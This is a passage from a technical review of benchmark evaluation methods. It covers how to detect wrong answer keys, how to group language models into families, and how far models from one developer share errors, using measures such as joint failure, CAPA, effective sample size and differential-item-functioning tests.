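This is the two-parameter model with a floor $c_i$, which allows for guessing, and a ceiling $d_i$, the chance that an arbitrarily strong model matches the key. On a sound question the ceiling should be near 1. Land and Bikel fit each question twice, once with the ceiling fixed at 1 and once at 0, and compare the fits. If a ceiling of 0 fits better, stronger models are less likely to match the key, which suggests the key is wrong.

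They applied this to 114 models and seven benchmarks. Of the 200 most suspicious questions, excluding those with no single best answer, 95% had wrong answer keys. A much simpler check, how often the ten strongest models' answers differ from the key, reached 91.5%. Both figures are probably somewhat too high, because the judge, GPT-5.4, is a strong model and was evaluating the arguments of other strong models.

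A wrong answer key usually produces a shared failure, because strong models from every developer reject it. The failure looks family-specific only if the other families reproduce the key's mistake. Land and Bikel found that Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, which scores other models' answers, agreed with suspect keys 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. They suspect that its training data overlapped with the benchmarks or that its developer tuned it to them. If most families had learned a benchmark's published answers, the one family that had not would seem to fail the wrongly keyed questions it answered correctly. This is worth checking for, but it is not a known pattern, and the other scoring models showed no such tendency.

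The statistics can also flag questions whose answer keys are correct. On six questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions whose keys Land and Bikel treat as correct, weak models guessed and strong ones chose the same plausible wrong option. This pattern looks just like a wrong key in the response matrix, so someone has to work out the answer independently. A varied set of models helps, because answers from models with shared training data are not independent evidence. Truong and colleagues recommend including models from at least ten organisations, and Land and Bikel warn that their method may be less precise where one family dominates.

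### Where a family ends

All of these comparisons depend on which models the evaluator puts in a family. Wunderlich groups them by developer, which mixes generations and produces averages that don't describe any model in the family. Google's 45% combines two Gemini 3 models that were always right with six Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 entries that average 27%. Anthropic's 11% combines Claude Opus 4.6 at 100% with eight other models at zero.

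Even closely spaced generations can perform very differently. On the vision sets of *Humanity's First Exam*, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 30.5% and Fable 5.2 scored 62.4%. Pooling generations can therefore attribute an older model's weakness to a current one. But testing only the newest generation may leave one or two models, too few to tell whether a failure is common to the family or specific to one model.

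Near-duplicate models add rows to a results table without adding much evidence. Google's eight entries in the car wash test include both Gemini 2.5 Pro and "Gemini 2.5 Pro EU". Land and Bikel limited this kind of overlap in their own selection by choosing models so that the patterns of right and wrong answers for any two correlated below 0.8.

Some developers make models by fine-tuning, or further training, another developer's base model. Counting these derivatives as separate families can hide a family-specific failure or create one. Suppose three developers build on the same base and all score 10% on a question, while three unrelated developers score 95%. If models are grouped by developer, the outside average for each failing family is 61%, too low for a family-specific failure. If they are grouped by base, one family scores 10% and the rest score 95%, so the failure is family-specific.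 In another case, family X scores 10%, six developers with a common base score 95%, and two unrelated developers score 45%. Counting every developer gives an outside average of 82.5%, so X has a family-specific failure. Counting the common base once lowers the average to 62%, and X no longer has one.

Some models could belong to more than one family. The DeepSeek model built on Llama 70B could be grouped with Meta's models because of its base, or with DeepSeek's because of its developer. Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's outputs, makes grouping even harder, because a model could pick up errors from the model of a company that made neither it nor its base.

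The right grouping depends on the purpose. A developer deciding what to retrain should group its own current models, since those are the ones it can change. A researcher who suspects that the base model causes the failures should include every model derived from it, whoever made it. The evaluator should choose the grouping before seeing the results, then repeat the calculation with at least one other, such as grouping by generation. A gap that appears under only one grouping may result from how the models were grouped.

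## How far models from one developer share their errors

Grouping models by developer is useful only if a developer's models tend to fail the same questions. They do, but models from different developers also share many failures. In most measurements, this overlap across developers is several times larger than the extra overlap among models from the same developer.

### Two ways to share an error

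When two models get the same question wrong, they may give the same wrong answer or different ones. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, therefore use two measures. Joint failure, $J$, is the number of questions both models get wrong divided by the number that at least one gets wrong. Error agreement, $E$, is the share of joint failures on which both give the same wrong answer.

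Suppose two models each answer 70 of 100 four-option questions correctly, and both are right on 60. Both are then wrong on 20 questions and at least one is wrong on 40, so $J$ is 20/40, or 0.5. If they choose the same wrong option on 16 of the 20, $E$ is 16/20, or 0.8. If they choose the same wrong option on only four, $E$ drops to 0.2 and $J$ stays at 0.5.

Many researchers use the correlation between two models' rows in the response matrix instead of $J$. The correlation is 0 when the models' failures are unrelated and 1 when they fail exactly the same questions. In the example it is 0.52, whichever wrong options the models choose. Family-specific failures involve models failing the same questions, so $J$ and the correlation are directly relevant to them, while $E$ is more of a clue to their cause.

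### The same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how much models' errors agree on two public leaderboards that use questions from MMLU. They took 349 downloadable models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options, from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. To choose these models, they began with the 500 most accurate and kept at most five from any individual who fine-tunes other people's models. They took 71 models from 15 companies, including proprietary models, and 14,042 four-option questions from Stanford's HELM leaderboard.

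When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the Hugging Face data and 60% on HELM. If models chose among the wrong options at random, they would agree 12.7% of the time on the Hugging Face data and 33% on HELM. Every Hugging Face pair and 97.5% of HELM pairs agreed more often than that.

Assuming that models choose among wrong options at random underestimates how often they agree by chance, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. If 70% of the wrong answers to a question go to one option and 15% to each of the other two, two models that err independently will still give the same wrong answer 53.5% of the time. Tieman and Markou get a fairer baseline by estimating chance agreement from other models' wrong answers to the same questions.

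Kim and colleagues then used regression to estimate how much each shared trait adds to two models' agreement. Coming from the same company added 0.066 on the Hugging Face data and 0.022 on HELM. On the Hugging Face data, having the same base architecture added another 0.076. A typical pair that shares both would therefore agree on about 54% of joint errors, against 40% for a pair that shares neither. The HELM regression has no separate term for architecture, so its 0.022 should include any effect of architecture too, which makes its small size more striking.

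The published standard errors for the Hugging Face regression are probably too small, because each model appears in 348 of the 60,726 pairs used as observations. On a third dataset, in which 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, the same-company effect was 0.021 and not statistically significant.

The paper's appendix repeats the regressions for questions that at least one model got wrong, which allows a rough estimate of $J$. Agreement on those questions is $J$ times $E$, so dividing by $E$ gives a joint failure rate of about 0.60 for a typical Hugging Face pair from different companies and 0.68 for one from the same company. On HELM the figures are 0.40 and 0.43. So models from the same company also fail the same questions somewhat more often.

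Some pairs of models share far more of their errors than average. On HELM, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 both failed about 22% of the questions, and they gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two, but the overlap suggests that models sold under different company names may not be different models. Two Llama models, one of which adds vision to the other's line, gave the same wrong answer to 97% of the questions they both failed.

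### Accurate models agree more, whoever built them

In the HELM regression, accuracy matters more than whether two models come from the same company. When both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average, their agreement rate on questions they both get wrong is 13.6 percentage points higher, about six times the same-company effect. On the Hugging Face data, the increase is 5.0 points, slightly less than the same-company effect.

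Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, examined this with a measure designed to remove the agreement that accuracy alone produces. They call it CAPA, for Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement:

$$\kappa_p=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}},\qquad c_{\text{obs}}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\sum_{o\in O(x)}p_1(o)\,p_2(o)$$

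$$c_{\text{exp}}=\bar p_1\bar p_2+(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\frac{1}{|O(x)|-1}$$

$D$ is the set of questions, $O(x)$ is the set of options for question $x$, and $p_1(o)$ and $p_2(o)$ are the probabilities that the two models assign to option $o$. Observed agreement, $c_{\text{obs}}$, is the chance that the models would choose the same option if each drew one according to its probabilities. Expected agreement, $c_{\text{exp}}$, is that chance for two unrelated models that match the real pair's average probabilities on the correct answer, $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$, and spread the rest evenly over the wrong options. CAPA is 0 when observed agreement equals expected agreement, positive when it is higher, and at most 1.

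An evaluator who has only the models' chosen answers can compute CAPA by giving each answer a probability of 1. For the two 70% models above, expected agreement is then 0.49 + 0.09/3, or 0.52. If they share 16 wrong answers, observed agreement is 0.76 and CAPA is 0.50; if they share four, the values are 0.64 and 0.25. Error consistency, the older measure that Goel and colleagues extended, counts any two wrong answers to the same question as agreement, so it is 0.52 in both cases.

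"Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight" applied CAPA, a measure of how similar two models' errors are that adjusts for their accuracy, to 130 models on MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard. It sorted the models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with those from other developers in the same band. Average CAPA rose strongly with accuracy on both benchmarks, and shared developers can't explain the rise because no compared pair had the same developer.

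It is less clear that the models themselves are converging. CAPA's estimate of chance agreement assumes that all wrong options are equally tempting. If models improve and their remaining errors fall mostly on questions with one very tempting wrong option or a wrong answer key, CAPA will rise even if the models aren't converging. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, which is evidence against difficulty as the explanation but doesn't rule out wrong answer keys. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) gives an example from GPQA in which all four models tested answered D but the listed answer is B.

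### Failing the same questions

*Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) gives the most detailed comparison of families using correlations between whole rows of results. It tested 17 vision-language models, which answer questions about images, from eight families. The families follow model lines rather than developers, so Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL count separately although Alibaba makes both. On VQAv2, a set of 20,001 questions, the average correlation was 0.67 within families and 0.53 between them. The corresponding averages were 0.59 and 0.46 on a second benchmark, and 0.73 and 0.58 on a third.

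The within-family figures depend heavily on one family. Of the 136 pairs, 15 come from the same family, and ten of those are pairs of Qwen2.5 models. Three of the Qwen2.5 models are fine-tuned versions of one 7-billion-parameter model. Another same-family pair is a single Molmo model run with two different prompts. Near-copies like these can produce much of the apparent structure in a response matrix. Ali looked for shared error patterns among 24 models after accounting for overall skill, in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026). The largest pattern came from one small model's preference for certain answer letters. With that effect reduced, only a marginal excess remained, which Ali traced to two near-duplicate pairs and the same small model.

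Bugaud also tested whether a program could recover the families from the errors alone. The program sorted the 17 models into eight groups by how strongly their errors correlated. The match with the real families scored 0.42 on the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for random grouping. A second measure, normalized mutual information, was 0.82, but it tends to be high when a few models are sorted into many groups. The errors are therefore related to family, but they would not identify it reliably.

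A correlation of 0.67 has a large effect on how much evidence several models provide. Averaging the results of $n$ unrelated models divides the random variation by $n$. If every pair has correlation $\rho$, the variation of the average is $1+(n-1)\rho$ times larger than that, so the models are worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. The formula comes from the survey statistician Leslie Kish. Five models correlated at 0.67 are worth 5/3.68, or about 1.4, and no number of such models can be worth more than 1/0.67, or about 1.5. An evaluator who sees five models from one family fail a question therefore has little more than one independent failure, and will learn more from new questions than from a sixth model.

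Five models from five different families are worth only 1.6 independent models if their errors have a correlation of 0.53. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the same formula to nine models from seven families that judged how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether one contradicts the other. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine were worth 2.18 independent models.

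Part of any such correlation arises because some questions are harder than others. Suppose every model has a 95% chance of success on each of half the questions and a 55% chance on each of the rest. Their results will correlate at 0.21 even if they err independently on each question. To check for this effect, Kohli used labels from 100 people per item and shuffled each model's errors among items on which people disagreed to a similar degree. The average correlation fell from 0.391 to 0.060, so difficulty for people explains little of the original figure, though some items may be hard for models without being hard for people. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, and about half of their wrong answers on those items were "contradiction", which suggests a common bias.

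More recent models show a smaller family gap than the models Bugaud tested. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On a mix of four fairly easy benchmarks, the average correlation was 0.528 within families and 0.459 across them. On MMLU-Pro, the averages were 0.402 and 0.380. The within-family averages come from only nine pairs, three each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and those pairs combine large models with small ones. Models closer in size might be more strongly correlated.

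### The same kinds of mistake

The difference between model families is largest when researchers compare kinds of mistake instead of individual questions. In *CRITICL*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) collected wrong answers to about 15,000 school and competition mathematics questions from small Qwen and Llama models. GPT-4o-mini labelled each wrong answer with up to five failure types, such as sign errors, skipped steps or misread problems. For each family, they combined three small models' results into a profile of how common each failure type was, then compared it with the profile of a model with 70 or 72 billion parameters.

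The rank correlation between the small models' profile and the large model's was 0.91 for Qwen and 0.88 for Llama, compared with 0.46 and 0.43 across families. Nine of the ten most common failure types matched within each family, and four matched across families. The labels seem reasonably sound, since GPT-4o-mini agreed with human annotators almost as well as the annotators agreed with one another.

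A second experiment tested whether these similarities were useful. Before each question, the researchers gave the large model examples of small models' mistakes with a critique of each. On three mathematics benchmarks, Qwen2.5-72B averaged 68.8% with ordinary worked examples, 70.3% with critiques of Llama's mistakes and 71.6% with critiques of Qwen's. Llama-3.1-70B averaged 63.3% with ordinary examples, 64.9% with critiques of Qwen's mistakes and 66.2% with critiques of Llama's. For both models, the other family's mistakes produced a little over half the gain that their own family's did. The difference between the two was 1.3 points for each model, and the researchers call the comparison preliminary.

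A profile doesn't show which questions a model fails. Two models could both make sign errors in a fifth of their wrong answers and never fail the same question. Profiles also average over thousands of mistakes, which removes most of the noise that keeps correlations between individual questions low, so 0.91 and 0.67 are not directly comparable. There are also only two families here. Still, this comparison gives the best evidence of the four that a weakness can persist across a family's sizes, and it suggests that a developer could look for weaknesses in a small, cheap model first.

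### Errors that cross company lines

Other comparisons show little sign that models from one developer share errors. Wu and colleagues grouped their 12 models by joint failure on the impossible-premise questions. The models fell into two clusters, and Claude Opus 4.7 was the least similar to every other model, including its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. But this is poor evidence against a Claude family effect, because $J$ depends so much on ability.

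*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) reports that, among pairs of different models, a Gemma model and a Qwen model made the most similar errors. Their errors were more alike than those of two Qwen models of different sizes. Tieman and Markou found that how models write may be a better guide to shared errors than who developed them. They compared 38 models' answers to open-ended prompts by measuring how well a file-compression program could compress two models' answers together. On all ten benchmarks, pairs whose answers compressed less well together tended to share fewer wrong answers, though the association was modest, averaging −0.22.

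At first sight, forecasting offers the most dramatic example of shared errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probabilities of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Each error was the forecast probability minus the outcome, which was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Between pairs of models, the errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, averaging 0.77. Leaving out questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training raised the average to 0.78. Spiro concludes that the three models behave like a single oracle with some noise.

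That conclusion is too strong, because a model's error depends on the outcome as well as the forecast, and both models are scored on the same outcomes. Suppose every event has a true chance of 20% or 80%, and two forecasters are each 20 points too high or too low, independently and at random. Their errors would correlate at 0.80 even though their misjudgements are unrelated. A correlation of 0.77 could therefore arise without any shared misjudgement. Better evidence of shared misjudgement is that all three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

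### How large the family part is

The table compares pairs of models from different families with pairs from the same family. For Kim and colleagues, "same" means the same company, with other characteristics held constant.

| Source | What it compares | Different families | Same family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, Hugging Face | Same wrong answer when both err | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Kim and colleagues, HELM | Same wrong answer when both err | 0.60 | 0.62 |
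| Bugaud, three image benchmarks | Correlation of results by question | 0.46 to 0.58 | 0.59 to 0.73 |
| Chen, mix of easier benchmarks | Correlation of results by question | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Chen, MMLU-Pro | Correlation of results by question | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Wu, He and colleagues | Rank correlation of failure types | 0.43 to 0.46 | 0.88 to 0.91 |

In every row but the last, the overlap between models from the same family is about 6% to 30% higher than between models from different families. For Kim and colleagues, this counts only agreement above random choice. In the Hugging Face data, the overlap is about 50% higher if the two models also share an architecture. Difficult questions and tempting wrong options contribute to the overlap between families, so it exaggerates how many blind spots all models share. Near-copies within a family also exaggerate the effect of belonging to the same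 family.

Models from one family can share a serious cluster of failures even when the average gap is small. Suppose two such models each fail 10% of 1,000 questions, and their errors are otherwise unrelated. If both have a 90% chance of failing each question in a ten-question cluster and about a 9% chance elsewhere, their results correlate at 0.07, the same as Chen's gap on the easier benchmarks. They would also correlate at 0.07 with no cluster if both had an 18% chance of failing each question in one half of the benchmark and a 2% chance in the other half. The correlation therefore doesn't show whether the family has a weakness that its developer could describe and repair, as in the first case, or only a slight general tendency, as in the second.

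The 40-question cluster of the invented family X would alone produce a correlation of 0.30 between two X models. That is larger than any of the gaps in individual questions above, so weaknesses that large are probably not typical. One family could still have such a weakness, since averaging over all families would dilute its effect.

Correlations between pairs of models also don't determine how often three or more models all fail the same question, as Chen proves. For example, three models could each fail 50 of 100 questions, with every pair failing 25 together, so that all the correlations are zero. All three might fail the same 25 questions, with each model failing another 25 alone. Or each pair might fail a different 25, with no question that all three fail. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, Chen found that all 67 models in a larger test failed the same 17 of 330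 problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted that they would all fail only 2.3%.

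## Testing each question for a difference between families

A correlation between two models' results measures how much their failures overlap, but it doesn't identify the questions behind the overlap. To find those, an evaluator has to check, for each question, whether a family does worse than equally able models from other families. Exam designers run the same check on groups of students to look for what they call differential item functioning, or DIF. *Differential Item Functioning* (Wainer and Holland, 1993) brought together the main methods for detecting it, and recent work on language models borrows from them.

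### Why a raw gap misleads

An arithmetic problem about cricket scores may be harder for students who have never seen cricket than for others who are equally good at arithmetic, which is an example of differential item functioning (DIF). If a class gets the problem wrong because it is behind in arithmetic, the problem is not at fault. Dorans and Holland (1992), in *DIF Detection and Description*, distinguish DIF from impact, the difference in results between two groups, which may reflect only a difference in ability.

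The invented results below are for one question, with 20 models from a family and 20 from elsewhere.

| Ability band | Family | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | 6 of 15 right (40%) | 2 of 5 right (40%) |
| Upper | 4 of 5 right (80%) | 12 of 15 right (80%) |
| All models | 10 of 20 right (50%) | 14 of 20 right (70%) |

The family trails by 20 percentage points overall but not at all within either band. The whole gap arises because its models are mostly weaker ones.

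Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, found a gap of this sort in 81 models' responses to HarmBench, a set of requests for harmful or copyrighted material. A model passes by not complying. Models available only through a company's own service averaged 77.6%, and downloadable models averaged 50.7%. When the researchers compared models with similar overall scores, none of the 398 prompts showed a significant difference between the two groups.

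### The Mantel-Haenszel test on one question

The Mantel-Haenszel test, which ETS, a large American testing organisation, uses to detect DIF, compares the groups within each ability band and then combines the bands. Suppose a family has 20 models and there are 40 others, with these results on one question:

| Ability band | Family right | Family wrong | Others right | Others wrong | All models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
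| Lower | 2 | 8 | 12 | 8 | 30 |
| Upper | 4 | 6 | 18 | 2 | 30 |

In the lower band, the others' odds of a correct answer are 12 to 8 and the family's are 2 to 8, so the others' odds are six times as high. In the upper band they are 13.5 times as high. The test combines the two into a common odds ratio. If band $s$ has $A_s$ other models right and $B_s$ wrong, $C_s$ family models right and $D_s$ wrong, and $N_s$ models in total, the ratio is

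$$\hat\alpha=\frac{\sum_s A_sD_s/N_s}{\sum_s B_sC_s/N_s}=\frac{(12\times 8)/30+(18\times 6)/30}{(8\times 2)/30+(2\times 4)/30}=\frac{6.8}{0.8}=8.5$$

At equal ability, other models' odds of answering correctly are about 8.5 times the family's. A ratio of 1 would mean no DIF. ETS describes the size of the gap with a second procedure, standardization, which averages the percentage-point gaps across bands, weighted by the number of family models in each. The gaps here are 40 and 50 points, and each band has ten family models, so the average is 45 points.

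To judge whether chance could produce such a ratio, the test compares the family's number of correct answers with the number expected if family made no difference. In the lower band, 14 of the 30 models were right, so the expected number for the ten family models is 4.67. In the upper band it is 7.33, which makes the expected total 12, but the family had six. With the usual correction for small counts, the test statistic is 9.9, and chance alone would produce a gap this large in either direction on about one question in 600.

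At that rate, a benchmark of 1,000 questions would contain one or two such gaps even if no family had any weakness. The calculation also treats the 20 family models as independent, but models from one family tend to fail the same questions, so the real odds of a false alarm are higher.

Mantel-Haenszel can miss differences between families too. If a family's weak models did better than their peers on a question and its strong models did worse, the two gaps could cancel and leave a ratio near 1. Test designers call this nonuniform DIF and can look for it with a logistic regression that lets the family gap change with ability.

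The score used to sort models into bands should exclude the other suspected questions but include the one under test. Under the Rasch model, two models with the same total have the same chance of being right on any question in that total, whatever their abilities, so a difference between families at equal totals can't come from ability. If the question is left out of the total, this no longer holds exactly, and the question can appear to have DIF when one family is simply weaker. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions, the effect of one question is tiny. Zwick (1989), in *When Do Item Response Function and Mantel-Haenszel Definitions of Differential Item Functioning Coincide?*, points out that even the full total gives no such guarantee beyond the Rasch model. Wide ability bands add a cruder error, since a family's models may be the weakest ones within each band.

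### Thirteen flagged prompts or one

Stewart and colleagues also used the test to compare 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models in three ability bands. Because they were testing 398 prompts at once, they simulated 5,000 response matrices in which the developer made no difference and recorded the largest test statistic in each. They set the cutoff so that only 5% of the simulated matrices had any prompt above it. In the real matrix, 13 prompts were above the cutoff.

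HarmBench mixes direct requests, requests set inside a longer scenario, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. When the researchers matched models on their performance on the same type of prompt instead of their overall performance, the test flagged one prompt instead of 13. When they matched within each of seven subject areas, it flagged two, both about cybercrime.

The 13 flags may have come from combining different abilities into one score. Whether a model reproduces a copyrighted passage probably depends mostly on whether it memorised the passage, which has little to do with declining to help build a weapon. Models matched on overall score can therefore still differ greatly in both respects.

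The other explanation, which Stewart and colleagues acknowledge is possible, is that narrower matching hid a real difference between developers. They estimated each narrow ability from the same prompts they were testing. If one developer's models are weak on a whole type of prompt, that weakness lowers their estimated ability on that type, and the test then finds no difference.

The invented families X and Y have the same overall accuracy, but X gets 10% of the 40 three-lookup questions right and Y gets 90%. Matching models on overall accuracy gives an odds ratio of 81 between X and Y on each of those questions. Matching on accuracy at three-lookup questions would compare X's models only with outside models that also fail nine in ten, if any exist, and no question would stand out. Both calculations are correct, but the second tests whether a particular question is harder for X than its general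 trouble with three lookups would predict. A developer looking for that general trouble needs the first.

### A family effect for every question

Zheng and Yang applied the idea on a much larger scale, matching models on dozens of abilities at once. They used published results from five benchmarks: MMLU, MMLU-Pro, BIG-Bench Hard, HellaSwag (choosing the sensible continuation of a passage) and WinoGrande (choosing which of two nouns fits a blank). Each response matrix covers between 1,823 and 5,000 models.

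They assigned models to five families, Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi, by searching the models' names for those words. Each model also has an owner, the person or company that uploaded it. A family is therefore a line of related models adapted by hundreds of owners, a looser grouping than a single developer's own products.

In the notation used for the Rasch model, their model is

$$\log\frac{p_{mi}}{1-p_{mi}}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}a_{ik}\theta_{mk}+\beta_i+\delta_{i,f(m)}$$

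The sum replaces the single ability of the Rasch model with $K$ abilities. Model $m$ has strength $\theta_{mk}$ in ability $k$, and $a_{ik}$ is how much success on question $i$ depends on that ability. As before, $\beta_i$ is the question's easiness. The last term, $\delta_{i,f(m)}$, is the residual family effect, the part of the log-odds of success on question $i$ associated with belonging to family $f(m)$ after accounting for ability and easiness. If a model's abilities contribute 1 to the log-odds and the question's easiness is 0.5, its chance of success is 82% with no family effect and 38% with a family effect of −2.

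Zheng and Yang estimate the abilities first, without using the family labels. They find the $K$ patterns that account for most of the variation in the response matrix, much as principal component analysis does with benchmark scores. To choose $K$, they try powers of two up to 256 and measure how well each predicts held-out models' answers to questions that were not used to estimate those models' abilities. They keep the smallest $K$ whose error is within one standard error of the lowest error.

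The chosen numbers of abilities were large: 128 each for BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU, 64 or 32 for MMLU-Pro depending on which half of the owners supplied the data, 16 or 64 for HellaSwag, and eight for WinoGrande. These "abilities" are only patterns that help prediction, and nobody has matched them to nameable skills.

With the ability term fixed, the program estimates each question's easiness and its five family effects. A penalty pulls the effects towards zero where the data give little support for them. The five effects on a question must sum to zero because only their differences are meaningful, as with abilities in the Rasch model. If one family's log-odds are 4 below those of the other four, which are equal, its effect is −3.2 and each of theirs is +0.8. If all five families do equally badly on a question, every effect is zero, so failures common to all models don't show up as family effects.

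The last step is to subtract the lowest of a question's five effects from the highest. This spread is 4 in the example. It would also be 4 if one family had an effect of +3.2 and the rest had −0.8, but that family would then be unusually strong on the question. The spread can be used to find questions on which families differ, but finding a family-specific failure also requires looking at the separate effects.

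### Scoring models on the questions where families differ least

Zheng and Yang used the spreads to test whether close rankings depend on family-sensitive questions. Within each subject or task, they sorted the questions into up to four bands by easiness and kept the half of each band with the smallest spreads. If a band had 40 questions, they kept 20 and counted each one twice. The resulting low-DIF set therefore has the same mix of subjects as the full benchmark, and roughly the same mix of easy and hard questions. They ran this selection three times, re-estimating the abilities from the retained questions each time, so that the most family-sensitive questions had less influence on the matching.

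Ranking a model on questions chosen using its own answers would be circular, so the owners were divided into two halves. Answers from one half's models determined which questions to keep, and the other half's models were scored on those questions. The halves then swapped roles. The rankings used one model per owner and family.

Any shorter test will reorder some close pairs by chance, so the researchers compared the low-DIF set with 1,000 random sets that had the same number of questions from each band. The table shows the share of near ties between families that changed order. The last two columns show how many percentage points higher the low-DIF rate was than the typical random rate, first with the main method of estimating abilities and then with an alternative.

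| Benchmark | Near ties | Low-DIF questions | Random questions | Excess | Excess, alternative method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 308 | 47.1% | 18.5% | 28.6 | 23.1 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 2,226 | 42.1% | 25.2% | 16.9 | 7.5 |
| MMLU | 3,235 | 40.7% | 16.3% | 24.4 | 9.2 |
| HellaSwag | 4,533 | 30.9% | 11.4% | 19.5 | 12.0 |
| WinoGrande | 5,574 | 33.8% | 34.7% | −0.9 | 2.7 |

Overall rankings barely changed. The Kendall correlation between the full and low-DIF rankings was between 0.900 and 0.948, where 1 means identical orders and about 0 means unrelated ones. Only 2.5% to 4.2% of all pairs of models from different families switched places.

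Nearly tied pairs reversed much more often. On MMLU-Pro, 47.1% of them reversed, close to the roughly 50% expected by chance, so which model led on the full benchmark barely predicted which would lead on the low-DIF half. On four of the five benchmarks, none of the 1,000 random sets reversed as many pairs as the low-DIF set did.

WinoGrande was the exception. It has only 1,267 questions, while the others have between 5,761 and 14,042. Using even a random half of its questions reversed more than a third of the near ties. The test's small size and instability made any family effect hard to detect.

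Family differences account for only part of the excess. After the main analysis, Zheng and Yang added a comparison of near-tied models from the same family but with different owners. On the four benchmarks with an excess, these pairs also reversed more often on low-DIF questions than on random ones, by about 10 percentage points. Choosing questions by their family spread evidently changes the test in another way too. Weaker separation between strong and weak models doesn't fully explain the excess, which remained when the random sets were matched for that. Pairs from different families reversed more often still, by a further 18.0 points on MMLU-Pro, 13.9 on MMLU, 9.3 on HellaSwag and 6.7 on BIG-Bench Hard. These additional differences are better estimates of the part of the excess due to family.

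The size of the excess depends on how the abilities are estimated. The alternative method, which fits the abilities directly to the right and wrong answers, cut the excess by more than half on BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU, to 7.5 and 9.2 points. Both figures are below the 10 points that same-family pairs showed under the main method. Zheng and Yang didn't repeat the same-family comparison with the alternative method, so it is unknown how much of the smaller excess is due to family. The evidence is strongest for MMLU-Pro.

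The low-DIF scoring also doesn't show that the full benchmarks put any one family at a consistent disadvantage. Every family's average shift changed direction at least once across the five benchmarks. Gemma models, for example, gained 2.0 points on MMLU and lost 0.5 on HellaSwag, with the same models in both comparisons. Llama models lost 1.5 points on HellaSwag and gained 0.1 on WinoGrande.

### Whether the effects recur in other owners' models

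Rank reversals are an indirect way to study weaknesses. To find family-specific failures, it is more useful to split the model owners into two halves and test whether a question that is unusually hard for one half's Phi models, for example, is also unusually hard for the other half's.

The family effects agreed to some extent between the two halves. Zheng and Yang estimated the effects separately in each half and compared them within bands of similar questions. The typical correlation ranged from 0.31 on HellaSwag to 0.59 on BIG-Bench Hard. Of the fifth of the questions with the largest spreads in one half, between 31.5% and 38.5% were also in the top fifth in the other half, where chance would give 20%. On those shared questions, the same family did best in both halves 44% to 73% of the time. Shuffling the questions 500 times never produced agreement as strong as the real agreement on any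 of these measures.

So the effects aren't all noise, and WinoGrande has them too, even though it shows no excess reversals. But more than 60% of the questions that one half of the owners would flag are not in the other half's top fifth. If an evaluator listed a family's worst questions using a single set of models, most of the list would be unreliable, even with hundreds of models.

Average effects for whole subjects and tasks were far more consistent between the two halves than effects for single questions. For each family on MMLU, MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard, the researchers took the two subjects or tasks with the most positive average effects in one half and the two with the most negative. In 58 of 60 cases, the effect had the same sign in the other half. Averaging over at least 20 questions removes much of the noise that makes the single-question lists unreliable.

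Models from different owners may share a base model, though, so agreement between them may show only that the base model's quirks survive fine-tuning. That would be useful to know, but it isn't evidence that the family's next generation will have the same quirks.

### What can produce a large effect

A question with a large residual family effect may be a fair test of something worth knowing that one family's models happen not to know, or its answer key or grader may be faulty. The calculation does not distinguish between these cases. Zheng and Yang do not claim that the low-DIF half is a better benchmark or that anyone should delete the other half. A developer who wanted to repair a model would do well to start with the questions in that other half.

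The effects don't show why the families differ, because a name such as Llama combines an architecture, training data, a training method and the habits of the people who adapt the model. The researchers also had language models label the questions' content, but no broad type of content reliably explained the differences.

The more serious difficulty is choosing how many abilities the ability term should include. If there are too few, an ordinary difference in skill looks like a family effect, which is one explanation for the 13 flagged prompts on HarmBench. Including too many can hide the weakness that the evaluator is looking for.

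Family X would be at risk of this. If X supplies a fifth of the models and all the others behave like Y, family membership accounts for about half the variation on each of the 40 cluster questions, and all 40 vary together. A program searching for abilities would pick up that sort of pattern even without family labels. One of the 64 or 128 abilities could become, in effect, "doing well on three-lookup questions". X's models would score low on it, and their residual family effects on those questions would be close to zero. The repeated selection might not help, because a cluster absorbed in the first round has small spreads, so it stays in the low-DIF set and keeps shaping the abilities.

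A method built this way is therefore better at finding isolated questions on which a family behaves oddly than at finding a large, coherent cluster, which a developer would most like to find. But Zheng and Yang designed it to avoid mistaking skill differences for family effects, and a generous ability term is the cautious choice for that purpose.

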